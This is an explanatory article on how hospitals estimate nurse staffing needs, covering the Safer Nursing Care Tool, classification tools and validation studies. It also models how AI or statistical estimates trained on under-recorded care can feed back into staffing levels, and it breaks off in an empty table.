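# AI estimates of need built from records written by the staff they ration

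## How hospitals estimate the need for nurses

Hospitals use various formal methods to estimate how many nurses a ward needs, and many start from what nurses write or score about their own patients. Managers use the estimate to decide how many posts to fund and where to send staff on a given day. Researchers have also begun to train statistical models that produce the estimate from hospital records, without anyone scoring patients by hand. Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020) reviewed decades of work on the subject in *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*. They list lower mortality, shorter stays and fewer omissions of necessary care among the outcomes that studies associate with higher nurse staffing.

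On a 30-bed medical ward in an English hospital, nurses spend the morning washing patients, giving medicines, checking blood pressures and writing up what they have done. At a set hour, a senior nurse places every patient in a category according to acuity (how ill or unstable the patient is) and dependency (how much help the patient needs with eating, moving or going to the toilet). Software gives each category a staffing weight and adds up the weights for all the patients. Adult wards at Calderdale and Huddersfield, an NHS trust (a body that runs public hospitals) in the north of England, report these categories three times a day, according to the trust's *Changes to Safecare categories to match SNCT from Monday 1 April 2024* (2024). A manager compares the total with the staff on duty and may move a nurse to another ward that looks more short-staffed. The nurses who stay provide the afternoon's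 care and write the notes, and the next score depends on those notes and on the same nurses' view of their patients.

Need is the nursing time that a group of patients requires to receive care of a stated standard. Nobody can observe it directly, because a researcher can time the care that nurses gave but not the care they would have given with more colleagues on the shift. Managers can see recorded need, which is read from what staff have written or scored, and estimated need, which a tool or model produces from those records. They can also see staffing, which English hospitals report as care hours per patient day. NHS England's *Care hours per patient day (CHPPD)* defines this as the hours that registered and unregistered ward staff worked, divided by the number of inpatients at one minute to midnight.

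Care that patients go without is much harder to see. Allen, Strange and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Socio‐Material Relations in Nurse Staffing Systems*, studied six health organisations in England and Wales, all of which judged quality mainly by counts of pressure ulcers, falls and medication errors. A head of nursing told them about a short-staffed ward with few pressure ulcers, where three patients waited until mid-afternoon for a wash and a patient's lunch went cold before anyone could help with it. Those counts would not include the late washes or the cold lunch.

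Even a large change in the scores can be hard to interpret. *Nurse Staffing Annual Capacity and Capability Report* (McKeown, 2024) gives the results of two audits of a 22-bed cardiovascular ward at South Tees Hospitals in north-east England. Staff put 46% of patients in the "stable but dependent" category in one audit and 16% in the next, while the share in the lowest category rose from almost nothing to 31%. The counts alone do not show whether the change came from the patients, the way staff scored them, or the definitions, which the trust was updating at about that time.

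### The main methods

In the professional judgement method, which Telford set out in Britain in the 1970s, experienced nurses decide how many staff each shift should have, and the number of posts is calculated from that. McKeown starts from a minimum of two registered nurses at all hours, which requires 11.5 whole-time equivalents (full-time posts or their part-time equivalent). Keeping two nurses on duty around the clock takes 336 hours a week, or about nine posts of 37.5 hours, and cover for leave, sickness and training accounts for most of the rest. The method uses no patient records, but past staffing influences the result, since Griffiths and colleagues found ample evidence that people's sense of how many staff a ward requires is anchored to how many it has had. Benchmarking, in which a hospital copies the staffing of comparable wards, has the same weakness.

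Fixed ratios replace the experts' plan with a rule. The Government of British Columbia's *mNPR hospital based care setting policy directive* requires one nurse for every four patients at all hours on general medical and surgical wards. In the Australian state of Victoria, Northern Health's *Published Safe Patient Care Act August 2026* (2026) sets a ratio of one to four for a ward's 22 cardiology beds and one to two for its six coronary care beds. That makes 8.5 nurses by day, which rounds up to nine, and a nurse in charge brings the requirement to ten. At night the cardiology ratio drops to one to eight, half the staffing British Columbia requires on its general wards. Such ratios are policy as much as measurement, and they do not change when patients are sicker or healthier than usual. California's law therefore also requires hospitals to run a second system that identifies patients who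 need more than the minimum.

Patient classification systems, also called acuity tools, are meant to measure that difference between patients. Staff sort patients into groups by the care they require, and each group has a staffing weight. Some systems use a single overall judgement of the patient, while others combine several ratings. For example, nurses using the Oulu Patient Classification, from Finland, rate each patient on six dimensions of care, and the weighted total puts the patient in one of four classes.

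Timed-task systems are more detailed. A nurse draws up a care plan for each patient, every task on the plan has a standard time, and the times add up to a workload. If two nurses turn a patient six times a day and each turn takes ten minutes, that task adds two nursing hours. GRASP, a commercial system widely used in the United States, works this way, and some task-based systems have more than 200 items. Specifying and timing every task is laborious, and any task left off the plan adds nothing to the calculated workload.

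The regression method starts with wards whose staffing somebody has judged adequate. Analysts fit a statistical relation between staffing on those wards and the features of their patients and hospital, then use it to estimate the staffing other wards need. RAFAELA, the Nordic system that contains the Oulu classification, uses a version of this. Nurses report how intense their work was, and regression finds the patient score at which they call staffing optimal. The estimates depend on these judgments, so if the nurses in the sample have got used to thin staffing, the formula will build their expectations into the estimates for every ward that adopts it.

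All these methods rely on averages. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the designers rarely report how much patients or tasks vary around the average, so it is unknown whether the differences cancel out across a ward or add up.

### Employing nurses and deploying them

A hospital decides how many staff a ward should employ, which British hospitals call the ward's establishment, and how many to deploy on each shift. It can use the same score for both decisions.

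Establishments change slowly, with formal reviews twice a year in the organisations that Allen and colleagues studied. Ward managers and senior nurses combined the scores, the quality figures and a written professional judgement into a proposal, which went through meetings with finance, operations and human resources before the executive director of nursing signed it off. Policy in Wales gives the three kinds of evidence equal weight, but nurses in both countries told the researchers that numbers counted for more than narrative in those meetings.

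The South Tees review of September 2024 shows how far the methods can diverge. For its inpatient wards, the classification tool recommended 1,093 WTE registered nurses and 424 health care assistants. Professional judgement put the figures at 856 and 630, and the budget paid for 755 and 586. The tool's total was close to that of professional judgement (1,517 posts against 1,486), but it included 237 more nurses and 206 fewer assistants. McKeown cautions that the tool miscalculates for small wards and leaves out patients who need one-to-one observation. The staffing recommended for 2025/26 matches the professional judgement figure to two decimal places in the cardiovascular wards and in the group covering digestive diseases, urology and general surgery.

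Nurses handle deployment largely among themselves, within hours. Allen and colleagues, who collected their data between 2021 and early 2023, found that hospitals rarely had enough staff to fill the planned roster and usually responded by moving nurses between wards. Only one of the six organisations then had live workload scores to guide the moves. In *Estimating Nurse Workload Using a Predictive Model From Routine Hospital Data*, Meredith, Saville and colleagues (2025) write that many English hospitals now score wards one to three times a day, using a classification designed for twice-yearly audits. Scoring errors on a single afternoon hardly affect an audit, which averages over at least 20 days, but a deployment decision may rest on that afternoon's scores alone.

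### A calculation with the Safer Nursing Care Tool

The Safer Nursing Care Tool (SNCT) is the most widely used method for setting ward staffing in England. It comes from the Shelford Group, an association of ten large English teaching hospital trusts. *Quality Indicators Linked to Nurse Staffing* (2026) reports that most English hospitals still use it, alongside professional judgement.

The weights in the Safer Nursing Care Tool, called multipliers, are the number of whole-time equivalent staff that one patient at a given level requires. They come from observations of wards that met a quality standard. The current values are hard to find, and hospitals obtain the tool under licence. Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool* dates the present version for adult wards to 2026, while NHS England's *Safer nursing care tool* dates it to 2023. According to both pages, all earlier versions are invalid.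 The latest openly available multipliers appear to be those in Shelford Group's *Safer Nursing Care Tool Implementation Resource Pack* (2013), which illustrate the method but are not valid for staffing a ward today.

The 2013 version has five levels. The table shows a realistic mix of patients for a full 30-bed ward, based on proportions reported by Meredith and colleagues and rounded to whole patients. Those proportions come from 1.36 million categorisations of patients in general and high-care wards at one English trust between 2017 and 2020.

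| Level | Patients | Multiplier (2013) | Number on ward | WTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal ward care meets their needs | 0.99 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 1a | Acutely ill, or unstable and more likely to deteriorate | 1.39 | 5 | 6.95 |
| 1b | Stable, but dependent on nurses for most or all daily activities | 1.72 | 18 | 30.96 |
| 2 | One organ system failing, or in need of support such as non-invasive ventilation | 1.97 | 2 | 3.94 |
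| 3 | Advanced breathing support, or support for several organs | 5.96 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 30 | 46.80 |

The ward should therefore employ 46.8 WTE. That figure covers registered nurses and assistants together and includes a 22% allowance for leave and training, so on a 37.5-hour week it is enough to have between eight and nine people on duty on average, day and night. The weights also include a fifth of the ward manager's time for management. Because the tool measures work rather than danger, a stable patient who needs help with everything counts for more than an unstable one who can wash and eat alone.

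Most of the total comes from Level 1b patients, and other hospitals record far fewer of them. Shrewsbury and Telford Hospital NHS Trust's *Bi Annual Nurse Staffing Review Appendices* (2025) shows that a group of wards had about 44% of beds at Level 0 and 46% at Level 1b in autumn 2024. With that mix, the same 30 beds would come to about 41 WTE. Some of the gap of about six posts must reflect a real difference in patients' needs, because the first set of figures includes high-care wards. Differences in how local staff score patients could also explain some of it.

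The 2013 pack has rules meant to limit such habits. No more than three senior staff per ward score the patients. They do this at 3 pm on a round of the beds and give each patient the highest level that applied in the previous 24 hours. Later versions added Level 1c, for patients under continuous observation, and Level 1d, for those who need two or more staff to observe them. Assessment units and wards made up mostly of single rooms now have their own multipliers.

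### From the record to the estimate

When nurses score patients by hand, as in the SNCT, they create a record for staffing. The nurse who scores knows this purpose, can see the patient, and may know about needs that nobody has charted. Scoring a 30-bed ward three times a day takes up to 30 minutes of a senior nurse's day in total, plus data entry, according to Meredith and colleagues.

Hospitals can instead use fixed rules to compute a score. With Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *HSP Adult in patient tool and Small Wards Data Capture template* (2026), staff rate each patient towards the end of the shift, and set rules turn the ratings into one of five dependency levels. Software can compute a score without these ratings by giving points to entries that nurses already make during care, such as observations, medicines and mobility assessments. This saves the half hour spent rating patients,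 but the score counts only recorded care. If nurses turn a patient every two hours but the chart shows only two turns, the patient is scored as having needed two.

A learned model gets its weights from a statistical fit to past data. Meredith and colleagues fitted one to predict the SNCT figure per patient from ages, diagnoses, ward transfers and an early warning score taken at admission. Its predictions were off by about 5% on average when tested on ward assessments held back from the fitting. MedPath's *Predicting Nurse Staffing Requirements From Routinely Collected Data* describes a further study that will attempt something similar across five trusts.

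The 2025 model's target variable, the quantity it learned to predict, was the score the nurses had entered. A low error means that its predictions agree closely with their scoring, but doesn't show whether that scoring matched the patients' need. The researchers argue that automation would be objective and remove or reduce a source of bias. That seems right for the daily temptation to skew a score, but the model still learns any skew in its training data.

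The two most important errors are under-recording, which makes estimates of need too low, and score inflation, which makes them too high. Under-recording happens when a need is missing from the records because nobody gave the care or nobody wrote it down. A matron told Allen and colleagues that short-staffed nurses put patients ahead of updating the information. She was talking about incident reports, but charting also takes time away from patients. Score inflation, or upcoding, means rating patients as needing more care than they do, for example to obtain more staff. Meredith and colleagues suspect some upcoding in their own data, where 59% of categorisations on general and high-care wards were Level 1b, though they add that dependent patients may stay longer and so be counted more often.

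On the example ward, scoring five Level 0 patients as Level 1b adds 3.65 WTE to the estimate, and scoring five Level 1b patients as Level 0 subtracts the same amount. Staff on a short-staffed ward have less time to write and more reason to exaggerate, so both errors can occur there in the same week. A total that looks about right may contain both.

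## What happens in theory when an estimate shapes its own data

An error in one afternoon's total affects how many nurses give and record the next round of care, so the error can grow or fade from one round to the next. Simple algebra shows when each happens.

### A model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, with invented numbers. A ward's need is n, in any convenient unit of nursing time, and its staffing is s. When s is smaller than n, patients go without the difference. Some of this unmet need still gets into the records, as when a nurse scores a patient as needing two people to turn them although nobody did. The rest leaves no trace. If k is the fraction that leaves no trace, recorded need is

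r = n − k(n − s) = (1 − k)n + ks.

If need is 100, staffing is 80 and k is 0.5, patients go without 20 units of care. Ten of those units are missing from the records, so recorded need is 90.

The hospital takes recorded need as its estimate and staffs the ward at a fraction b of it. A b of 0.95 might mean that the budget pays for 95% of what the tool recommends, or that one post in twenty is vacant. Staffing in the next round is then

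s(next) = b(1 − k)n + bks.

It stops changing when s(next) equals s. Solving for that level, s∗, gives

s∗ = b(1 − k)n / (1 − bk).

The table shows the result for a need of 100 and b = 0.95. The visible shortfall is the gap between estimated need and staffing, as a share of the estimate. The true shortfall is the gap between need and staffing, as a share of need.

| k | Staffing settles at | Estimated need | Visible shortfall | True shortfall |
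|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 79.2 | 83.3 | 5% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 65.5 | 69.0 | 5% | 34% |

The visible shortfall is 5% in every row because the hospital provides 95% of whatever the records show. Once staffing has settled, this figure is always 1 − b, so a manager can learn only about the hospital's budget from it, not about its patients. The true shortfall is (1 − b)/(1 − bk), which is about four times as large at k = 0.8.

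With k = 0.8, a ward's staffing falls from 100 to 95, then 91, 88 and 86, and reaches about 80 after ten rounds. This cut of a fifth can happen without anyone deciding to make it. Ten rounds take five years at two establishment reviews a year, but could take ten days if managers deploy staff from daily scores.

### When staffing recovers and when it does not

If the hospital staffs to the estimate in full (b = 1), the formula gives s∗ = n for any k below 1. A ward that starts at 70 with k = 0.8 has a recorded need of 76. It gets 76, then 81, then 85, and about 97 after ten rounds. Part of the unmet need always appears in the records, so the estimate stays above current staffing, and each round closes a fifth of the gap.

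With k = 1, recorded need equals staffing, whatever the patients require. If b is also 1, wards staffed at 70 and 95 both stay at those levels, and neither has a visible shortfall. If b is 0.95, staffing shrinks by 5% a round, falling from 100 to about 60 after ten rounds, and keeps shrinking. On a real ward, complaints and resignations would presumably force a change long before staffing fell that far.

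Retailers have the same problem with stock. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) explains that a shop's recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock, so customers who found an empty shelf never appear in the data. That corresponds to k = 1. *Censored Data Forecasting* (2024) simulates the resulting "spiral-down", in which a forecast that ignores lost sales lowers the stock, which loses more sales and lowers the next forecast. The paper adds that any real inventory manager would correct the figure. Senior nurses can do that for a ward, unless they have got used to the lower staffing.

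### Adding score inflation

Suppose that nurses' scoring multiplies recorded need by a factor u. The hospital now provides ub units of staffing for each unit it would have recorded without inflation, and the steady state becomes

s∗ = ub(1 − k)n / (1 − ubk), as long as ub is at most 1.

If u = 1/b, then ub = 1 and s∗ = n. On the ward with b = 0.95 and k = 0.8, inflating the scores by about 5% raises staffing from 79 to 100. Estimated need is then 105, so staffing still appears 5% short, but patients are getting all the care they need.

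Suppose the hospital audits the scores and removes the inflation, but does nothing about the missing records. Staffing falls back towards 79, and the estimate drops from 105, which was 5 units too high, to 83, which is 17 too low. A switch from hand scoring to a score computed from chart entries could have this effect.

This doesn't justify upcoding, because nurses don't know b or k and so can't choose the right u. Inflation of 20%, for example, would give the ward 114 units of staffing for a need of 100. Where wards share a pool of staff, the extra nurses would also leave fewer for other wards. Observational studies are needed to measure k and u in practice.

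### What the model leaves out

The model's reassuring result for b = 1 depends on its assumption that need is constant. Suppose need is 80 on half of all days and 120 on the other half, and the ward has the same number of staff every day, matched to average recorded need. Records are complete on quiet days, but on busy days, with k = 0.8, they omit most of the need that exceeds staffing. Staffing settles at 87, although average need is 100 and the hospital is paying for everything the estimate recommends. Averaging over more days does not help, because the records omit need on every busy day.

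Patients' needs also change, and thin staffing may contribute. A patient whom nobody helps out of bed may become more dependent, and the records would capture part of the added need. That could slow the decline in staffing, but the patient would be worse off. Nurses who leave take their knowledge of the patients and the scoring rules with them, and their replacements may chart more or less than they did. The value of k probably also varies with the level of staffing. Nurses who are slightly short of time may still finish their notes, while a severe shortage could prevent most charting.

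A steady state doesn't require the straight-line relation, however. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) retell an argument about public forecasts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, made in 1954. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side, any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must meet the diagonal, where the forecast comes true. A bent curve can meet the diagonal several times, and then two wards with identical patients could settle at different levels because they started with different staffing.

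### Runaway feedback between wards

Competition for a shared resource can make the loop more extreme. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) modelled an officer who visits one of two areas each day and logs crimes only there. The officer chooses the area at random, in proportion to the crimes logged in each so far. This is mathematically the same as drawing from an urn of red and black balls, where the colour drawn decides the area and a crime discovered there adds a ball of the same colour.

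If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually goes only to the second area. A simulation of the urn with data from Oakland, California, sent all patrols to the busier of two districts, although estimated drug use would have justified sending only 57% there.

Residents' reports weaken the effect because they enter the log wherever the officer is, but Ensign and colleagues found that the reports did not remove it. On a ward, a patient's age or diagnosis plays a similar role because it is usually on record no matter how few nurses are on duty.

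Nursing has a ceiling that the urn lacks, because once patients have all the care they need, extra staff have no unmet need left to uncover. Below that ceiling, the feedback can still do a lot of damage. Suppose two wards each need 100 units of staffing but share 190 in proportion to recorded need, k is 1, and staff on ward A score need 10% too high. If both wards start at 95, ward A rises to 99.5 and then 104, and the wards settle at 110 and 80. If the records contained all need (k = 0), the same inflation would give them 99.5 and 90.5, so the feedback widens the gap from 9 units to 30.

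Ensign and colleagues propose discounting discovered crimes according to how often police visit the area. If the officer visits an area on 90% of days, the system discards 90% of the crimes discovered there, and the log then converges to the true ratio. This works because the visit rate is known from the system's own assignments, and because the model assumes that each visit uncovers crime at the true rate. Hospitals know their staffing, but they don't know how much a missing nurse would have recorded, so they can't calculate a similar discount.

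### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers call such loops performative prediction. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the term in *Performative Prediction* (2020) for cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a "distribution map", which gives the data that would result from using each possible model.

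"Performative Prediction" defines two ways for a model to be good. A performatively stable model fits the data produced by its own use at least as well as any other model fits those data, so retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the smallest prediction error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. The two can differ. Repeated retraining leads to a unique stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is well behaved.

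*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses a model with the same algebra as the staffing loop. In this model, the average outcome is α times a stable signal plus β times the prediction in use. Retraining with the usual squared error converges to α/(1 − β) times the signal if β is between −1 and 1. For staffing, the signal is need, α is 1 − k and β is bk. With k = 0.8 and b = 0.95, the estimate settles at 0.2/0.24, or 83% of need, as in the table.

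Hardt concludes that the ranking of alternatives stays correct even though the absolute numbers do not. If k and b are the same everywhere, every ward's estimate will be 83% of its need. A manager could use those estimates to share out a fixed number of nurses, but not to decide how many the hospital should employ. If k varies, the ranking can be wrong too. A ward with a need of 100 and k = 0.8 gets an estimate of 83, while one with a need of 90 that keeps better records (k = 0.5) gets 86.

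A model at a stable point can look successful because the data do not refute it, a situation Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare to an echo chamber. If the software predicts 83 and nurses record 83, the measured error is zero. They also distinguish learning, in which a model predicts well by fitting the world as it is, from steering, in which it predicts well by changing the world to fit its predictions. If a staffing model's accuracy improves after a hospital starts using it, the reason may be that wards have come to resemble its predictions.

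A different learning method would not necessarily help. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that update continuously also converges to stability. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which stable points are arbitrarily far from optimal.

The bank's prediction changes whether the borrower defaults, and the bank can observe the default. In the basic staffing loop, by contrast, need stays at 100 and only its record changes. Even a performatively optimal model would therefore have the wrong target, because it would minimize error against the record rather than against need. With k = 1 and b = 1, estimates of 70 and 95 both have zero error against the record.

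### Self-fulfilling predictions in medicine

Clinical prediction models have a closely related problem. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has offered palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital introduces a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and treats only patients with a good prognosis, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, the difference in survival between the groups widens, and the model becomes better at telling them apart.

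Retraining can make such a prediction worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gives a group of transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose predicted chance is below 10%. The patients die without it, and a model retrained on their records predicts 0%. The paper also describes the opposite loop, in which a model warns of septic shock, doctors prevent it, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

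A hospital that acts on a staffing model could see a similar reversal. Suppose the ward at 79, with its estimate of 83, receives enough nurses to reach 100. The nurses now give and chart the care that was missing, and recorded need rises to 100. By the usual test the model has become less accurate, although patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple setting with two treatment options. If a model's predicted risks match the observed ones both before and after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only for patients to whom the choice between the two made no difference.

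*From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) warns of the same gap in models of disease over time. These models can remain accurate under existing care and still be unreliable about what would happen under different care. A staffing decision requires estimating what care patients would receive, and what the records would contain, if there were more nurses.

### Why records and staffing cannot reveal need

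Rearranging the equation for recorded need gives

n = r + (r − s) × k/(1 − k).

True need is the estimate plus a multiple of the visible shortfall, and the multiple depends on k. Suppose a hospital sees staffing of 79.2 and recorded need of 83.3. True need is then 83 if k is 0, 88 if k is 0.5, 100 if k is 0.8, and 121 if k is 0.9. All four values fit the data perfectly. Allowing for inflation adds another unknown. Ten more years of records from a ward in its steady state would not show which value is right, because they would repeat the same two numbers.

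Records from a ward whose staffing is still changing contain more information. Hardt shows that two retraining steps are enough to recover the strength of the feedback, provided the predictions are still changing and the signal is constant. In the equivalent calculation for a ward, staffing falls from 90 to 87.4 and recorded need falls from 92 to 89.9. Dividing the change in recorded need by the change in staffing gives k = 0.8, and the formula then gives a need of 100.

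The condition that need stays constant is strict. If need rises from 100 to 102 between the two rounds, recorded need falls only to 90.3. The same calculation then gives k = 0.65 and a need of 96, so the rise in need has lowered the estimate. Hardt notes that the method fails in general when the signal or the feedback varies over time, unless the analyst can restrict how they vary.

Comparing well-staffed days with badly staffed ones has the same problem, because managers send nurses where they think patients need them. If staffing rises and falls exactly with need, recorded need will rise and fall with both. An analyst would see one extra unit of recorded need for each extra unit of staff, whatever the value of k.

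Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. If a prediction is a fixed function of the features of a case, no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from that of the features without further assumptions. Random variation in the predictions solves the problem, and so can a cut-off if cases on either side of it are otherwise alike. Rounding a requirement of 8.5 nurses up to nine and 8.4 down to eight would create such a cut-off. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) likewise uses deliberate changes to the predictions, modelled on randomised trials, to detect whether they affect outcomes.

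A hospital therefore needs either staffing that varies for reasons unrelated to its patients, from which it might estimate k, or a measure of need that does not come from the ward's own records. Researchers who evaluate diagnostic tests face the same choice, which *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) traces to work from 1983 on tests whose results influence who has a biopsy. If only patients with a positive result have a biopsy, nobody finds out how many cases the test missed.

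### When retraining helps

Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining the model. Whether that helps depends largely on b. For example, a model that uses only patients' ages and diagnoses, fitted when the ward with k = 0.8 had 79 units of staff, predicts a need of 83. If the hospital then funds the estimate in full but never retrains the model, staffing rises to 83 and stays there. If it keeps retraining, the new staff's records raise the estimate to 87 in the next round and eventually to 100.

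If the hospital funds only 95% of the estimate, retraining can have the opposite effect. A model fitted while the ward was fully staffed predicts 100, so without retraining it would keep staffing at 95. Retraining it every round on the latest records would bring staffing down to 79. However, the predictions of a model that isn't retrained will go out of date if the ward starts to take sicker patients.

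*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for clinical risk scores. Simple updating is appropriate if nobody acts on the score. When doctors do act on it, repeated updating can converge to a score that correctly predicts patients' risk after intervention, but not the risk they would face without it. A staffing estimate can similarly become an accurate forecast of how much care a short-staffed ward will record.

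New data help more when they come from outside the loop. Hardt shows that when language models are trained on a mixture of human text and their own output, a constant share of fresh human text, however small, is enough for them to converge to the original source. With no fresh text, the model stays where it is. Outside measurements of need could serve the same purpose in staffing, but a small share would not be enough when b is below 1, because every round pulls the estimate down again. With b = 0.95 and k = 0.8, replacing a tenth of the training records with accurate outside measurements raises the estimate from 83 to 89, and replacing half raises it to 97.

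Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether retraining is working. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) retrained image classifiers over 90 rounds on growing datasets that the classifiers had partly labelled themselves. Their bias towards labelling pictures as dogs grew, and grew faster when they supplied 80% of the new labels than when they supplied 50%. Accuracy still improved, by 1.6 and 2.4 percentage points respectively, because there was more data. A hospital that checks each new version of a staffing model only against its own records could see the error fall every year while the estimate moves further from what patients need.

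## Studies comparing staffing tools with each other and with nurses' judgement

A ward's records and staffing cannot show how much care its patients need, so researchers testing a staffing tool have to compare its estimates with something else, usually another tool or the opinion of the nurses on duty. These comparisons are fairly informative about which wards are busier than others, but much less so about how many nurses a ward should have.

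### What the tests measure

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Studies of staffing tools mostly report inter-rater reliability, which is high if two nurses who score the same patient choose the same category. Correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Agreement is stricter because the figures must match. Criterion validity is how closely a tool's results correspond to an outside measure that people accept as correct.

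Suppose two tools estimate how many nurses two wards need.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Ward 2 | 30 | 45 |
| Both wards | 50 | 75 |

The correlation between the tools is 1. With only two wards, that happens whenever both tools rank them in the same order, but the correlation would also be 1 across a hundred wards if Tool B always gave 50% more nurses than Tool A. Both tools assign 60% of the staff to Ward 2, but their totals differ by 25 nurses.

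Correlation cannot detect under-recording that affects every ward equally, because estimates that are all 83% of need correlate perfectly with need. Inter-rater reliability cannot detect it either, since two nurses reading the same incomplete chart may well give the same score.

Dellesjö, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Tool for Nursing Acuity Measurement*, developed and tested a Swedish tool with 67 items covering basic and advanced nursing care. Ten nursing staff scored 25 written cases. The intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if all of them had given identical scores, was 0.96 for basic care and 0.91 for advanced care. These values apply to the average of the ten raters' scores, and the standard conversion gives about 0.68 and 0.49 for a single rater. Staff who use the tool on a ward score patients together, which should improve reliability. However, the written cases gave every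 rater the same information, whereas on a ward one nurse may notice a need that another misses.

The Swedish tool also ranked wards as the researchers expected. Patients on a medical and stroke ward scored higher for basic care than those on a cardiac ward, and two groups of stroke patients in different hospitals scored about the same. But the weights came from staff discussion, without timings, and the researchers did not test whether a ward staffed by its scores would have enough nurses.

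Finding a good criterion for testing a staffing tool is harder than getting two nurses to agree when they use it. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring patient acuity and nursing care needs in South Korea*, assessed the criterion validity of one hospital's tool by comparing it with two other Korean tools, using the records of more than 50,000 patients. If the older tools leave out some kind of work, a new one can pass this test by leaving it out too. The usual alternative is to compare a tool with clinical judgement, and the two don't always agree. *Validation of the Gaslini Pediatric Nursing Score©* reports substantial agreement between raters for a tool used in an Italian children's hospital, but only fair agreement with clinical judgement, and does not treat the tool's validity against that criterion as established.

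### The reviews and their verdict

Reviewers have criticized this evidence for half a century. In 1973 Aydelotte compiled a bibliography of over 1,000 studies, found little evidence that the methods were valid or even reliable, and concluded that "although the intent of the methodologies is admirable, all are weak." A review for the British health department in 1982 counted more than 400 systems. In 1994 Edwardson and Giovannetti found no published scientific evidence for several commercial systems widely used in North America, including GRASP. Fasoli and Haddock reviewed 63 sources in 2010 and judged that the systems were not accurate enough for allocating resources.

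Griffiths and colleagues recount this history in their 2020 review. They also looked at 37 more recent sources and reached much the same conclusion. Thirteen described another new or adapted tool. The reviewers found no basis for preferring any particular tool and no evidence that the tools help hospitals make better use of a given number of nurses. Where patients had benefited, the hospitals had generally also increased their staffing. The reviewers recommend that researchers study the existing tools instead of inventing new ones.

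Edwardson and Giovannetti also asked whether tools had changed staffing levels or whether "predetermined staffing levels" had changed the tools' results. This was an early version of the question about the feedback loop, and none of the studies they reviewed could settle it. Twenty-five years later, Griffiths and Saville (2019), in *Tools & systems to determine nurse staffing requirements*, thought that historical staffing may well influence the results, "despite the apparent objectivity".

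The clearest evidence that tools disagree is a 1992 comparison by O'Brien-Pallas, Cockerill and Leatt, which both of these reviews describe. The researchers applied five systems to the same 256 patients. The results correlated highly, but the average requirement ranged from 6.65 to 11.18 hours of nursing per patient day, so the lowest estimate was less than 60% of the highest. On a full 30-bed ward, the difference would be 136 hours a day, or about 25 full-time posts before any allowance for leave.

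Such differences can come from how the tools classify patients, as a smaller study shows. Guardalupe, Brum and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of patient classification systems for dimensioning nursing staff*, scored patients on a 45-bed medical unit in southern Brazil with two tools that the national nursing council recommends. Over 30 days they made 1,248 classifications with each. The Fugulin tool put 55% of them in the lowest category, "minimal care", while the Perroca tool put 63% in the next one up, "intermediate care". The unit had 60 staff, which was too many by the Fugulin estimate of 53 and too few by the Perroca estimate of 67.

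This gap comes from how the tools sort patients. The Perroca tool gives points for planning care, emotional support and health education, and the Fugulin tool does not. Inconsistent scoring does not explain the gap, because after training the two raters agreed on 93% of assessments with either tool. The staffing weights do not explain it either, because the council sets the same hours for each category for both tools. Guardalupe and colleagues do not say which tool is more accurate, and their data could not show it. Griffiths and colleagues report a similar pattern in other comparisons, where tools that covered more aspects of care tended to give higher estimates, and in one case a new tool doubled the requirement.

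In the theoretical example, a ward lost about a fifth of its staff through the loop, which is less than the gap between the two Brazilian tools. A hospital whose staffing had fallen that far could probably still find a recognised tool that rated its staffing as adequate.

### A year of scores from the Safer Nursing Care Tool

Griffiths, Saville and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of the Safer Nursing Care Tool to measure nurse staffing requirements*, published the first independent evaluation of the SNCT. They followed 81 medical and surgical units in four hospital trusts through 2017. At least twice a day, the nurse in charge of the shift entered the number of patients at each SNCT level. The nurse also reported whether the last shift had enough nursing staff to provide quality care, whether staff had left necessary care undone because there were too few of them, and whether they had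 missed breaks for the same reason.

The researchers used the multipliers to convert the patient counts into required hours of care, taking out the 22% allowance for leave and adding time for patients who needed one-to-one supervision. They compared this figure with the hours staff had worked according to the electronic roster. For the question about quality, they could link all the necessary data on 22,364 unit days.

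They first examined how steady the estimates were. An audit with the tool may cover as few as 20 days, so they drew 1,000 random samples of 20 days for each unit and measured how much the averages varied. The 95% confidence interval extended 4.1% either side of the mean on average, and 13.5% in the least predictable unit. The average interval was about 1.5 posts either way.

| Days of scores | Average width of interval (WTE) | Units with a width of 2 WTE or less | Units with a width of 1 WTE or less |
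|---|---|---|---|
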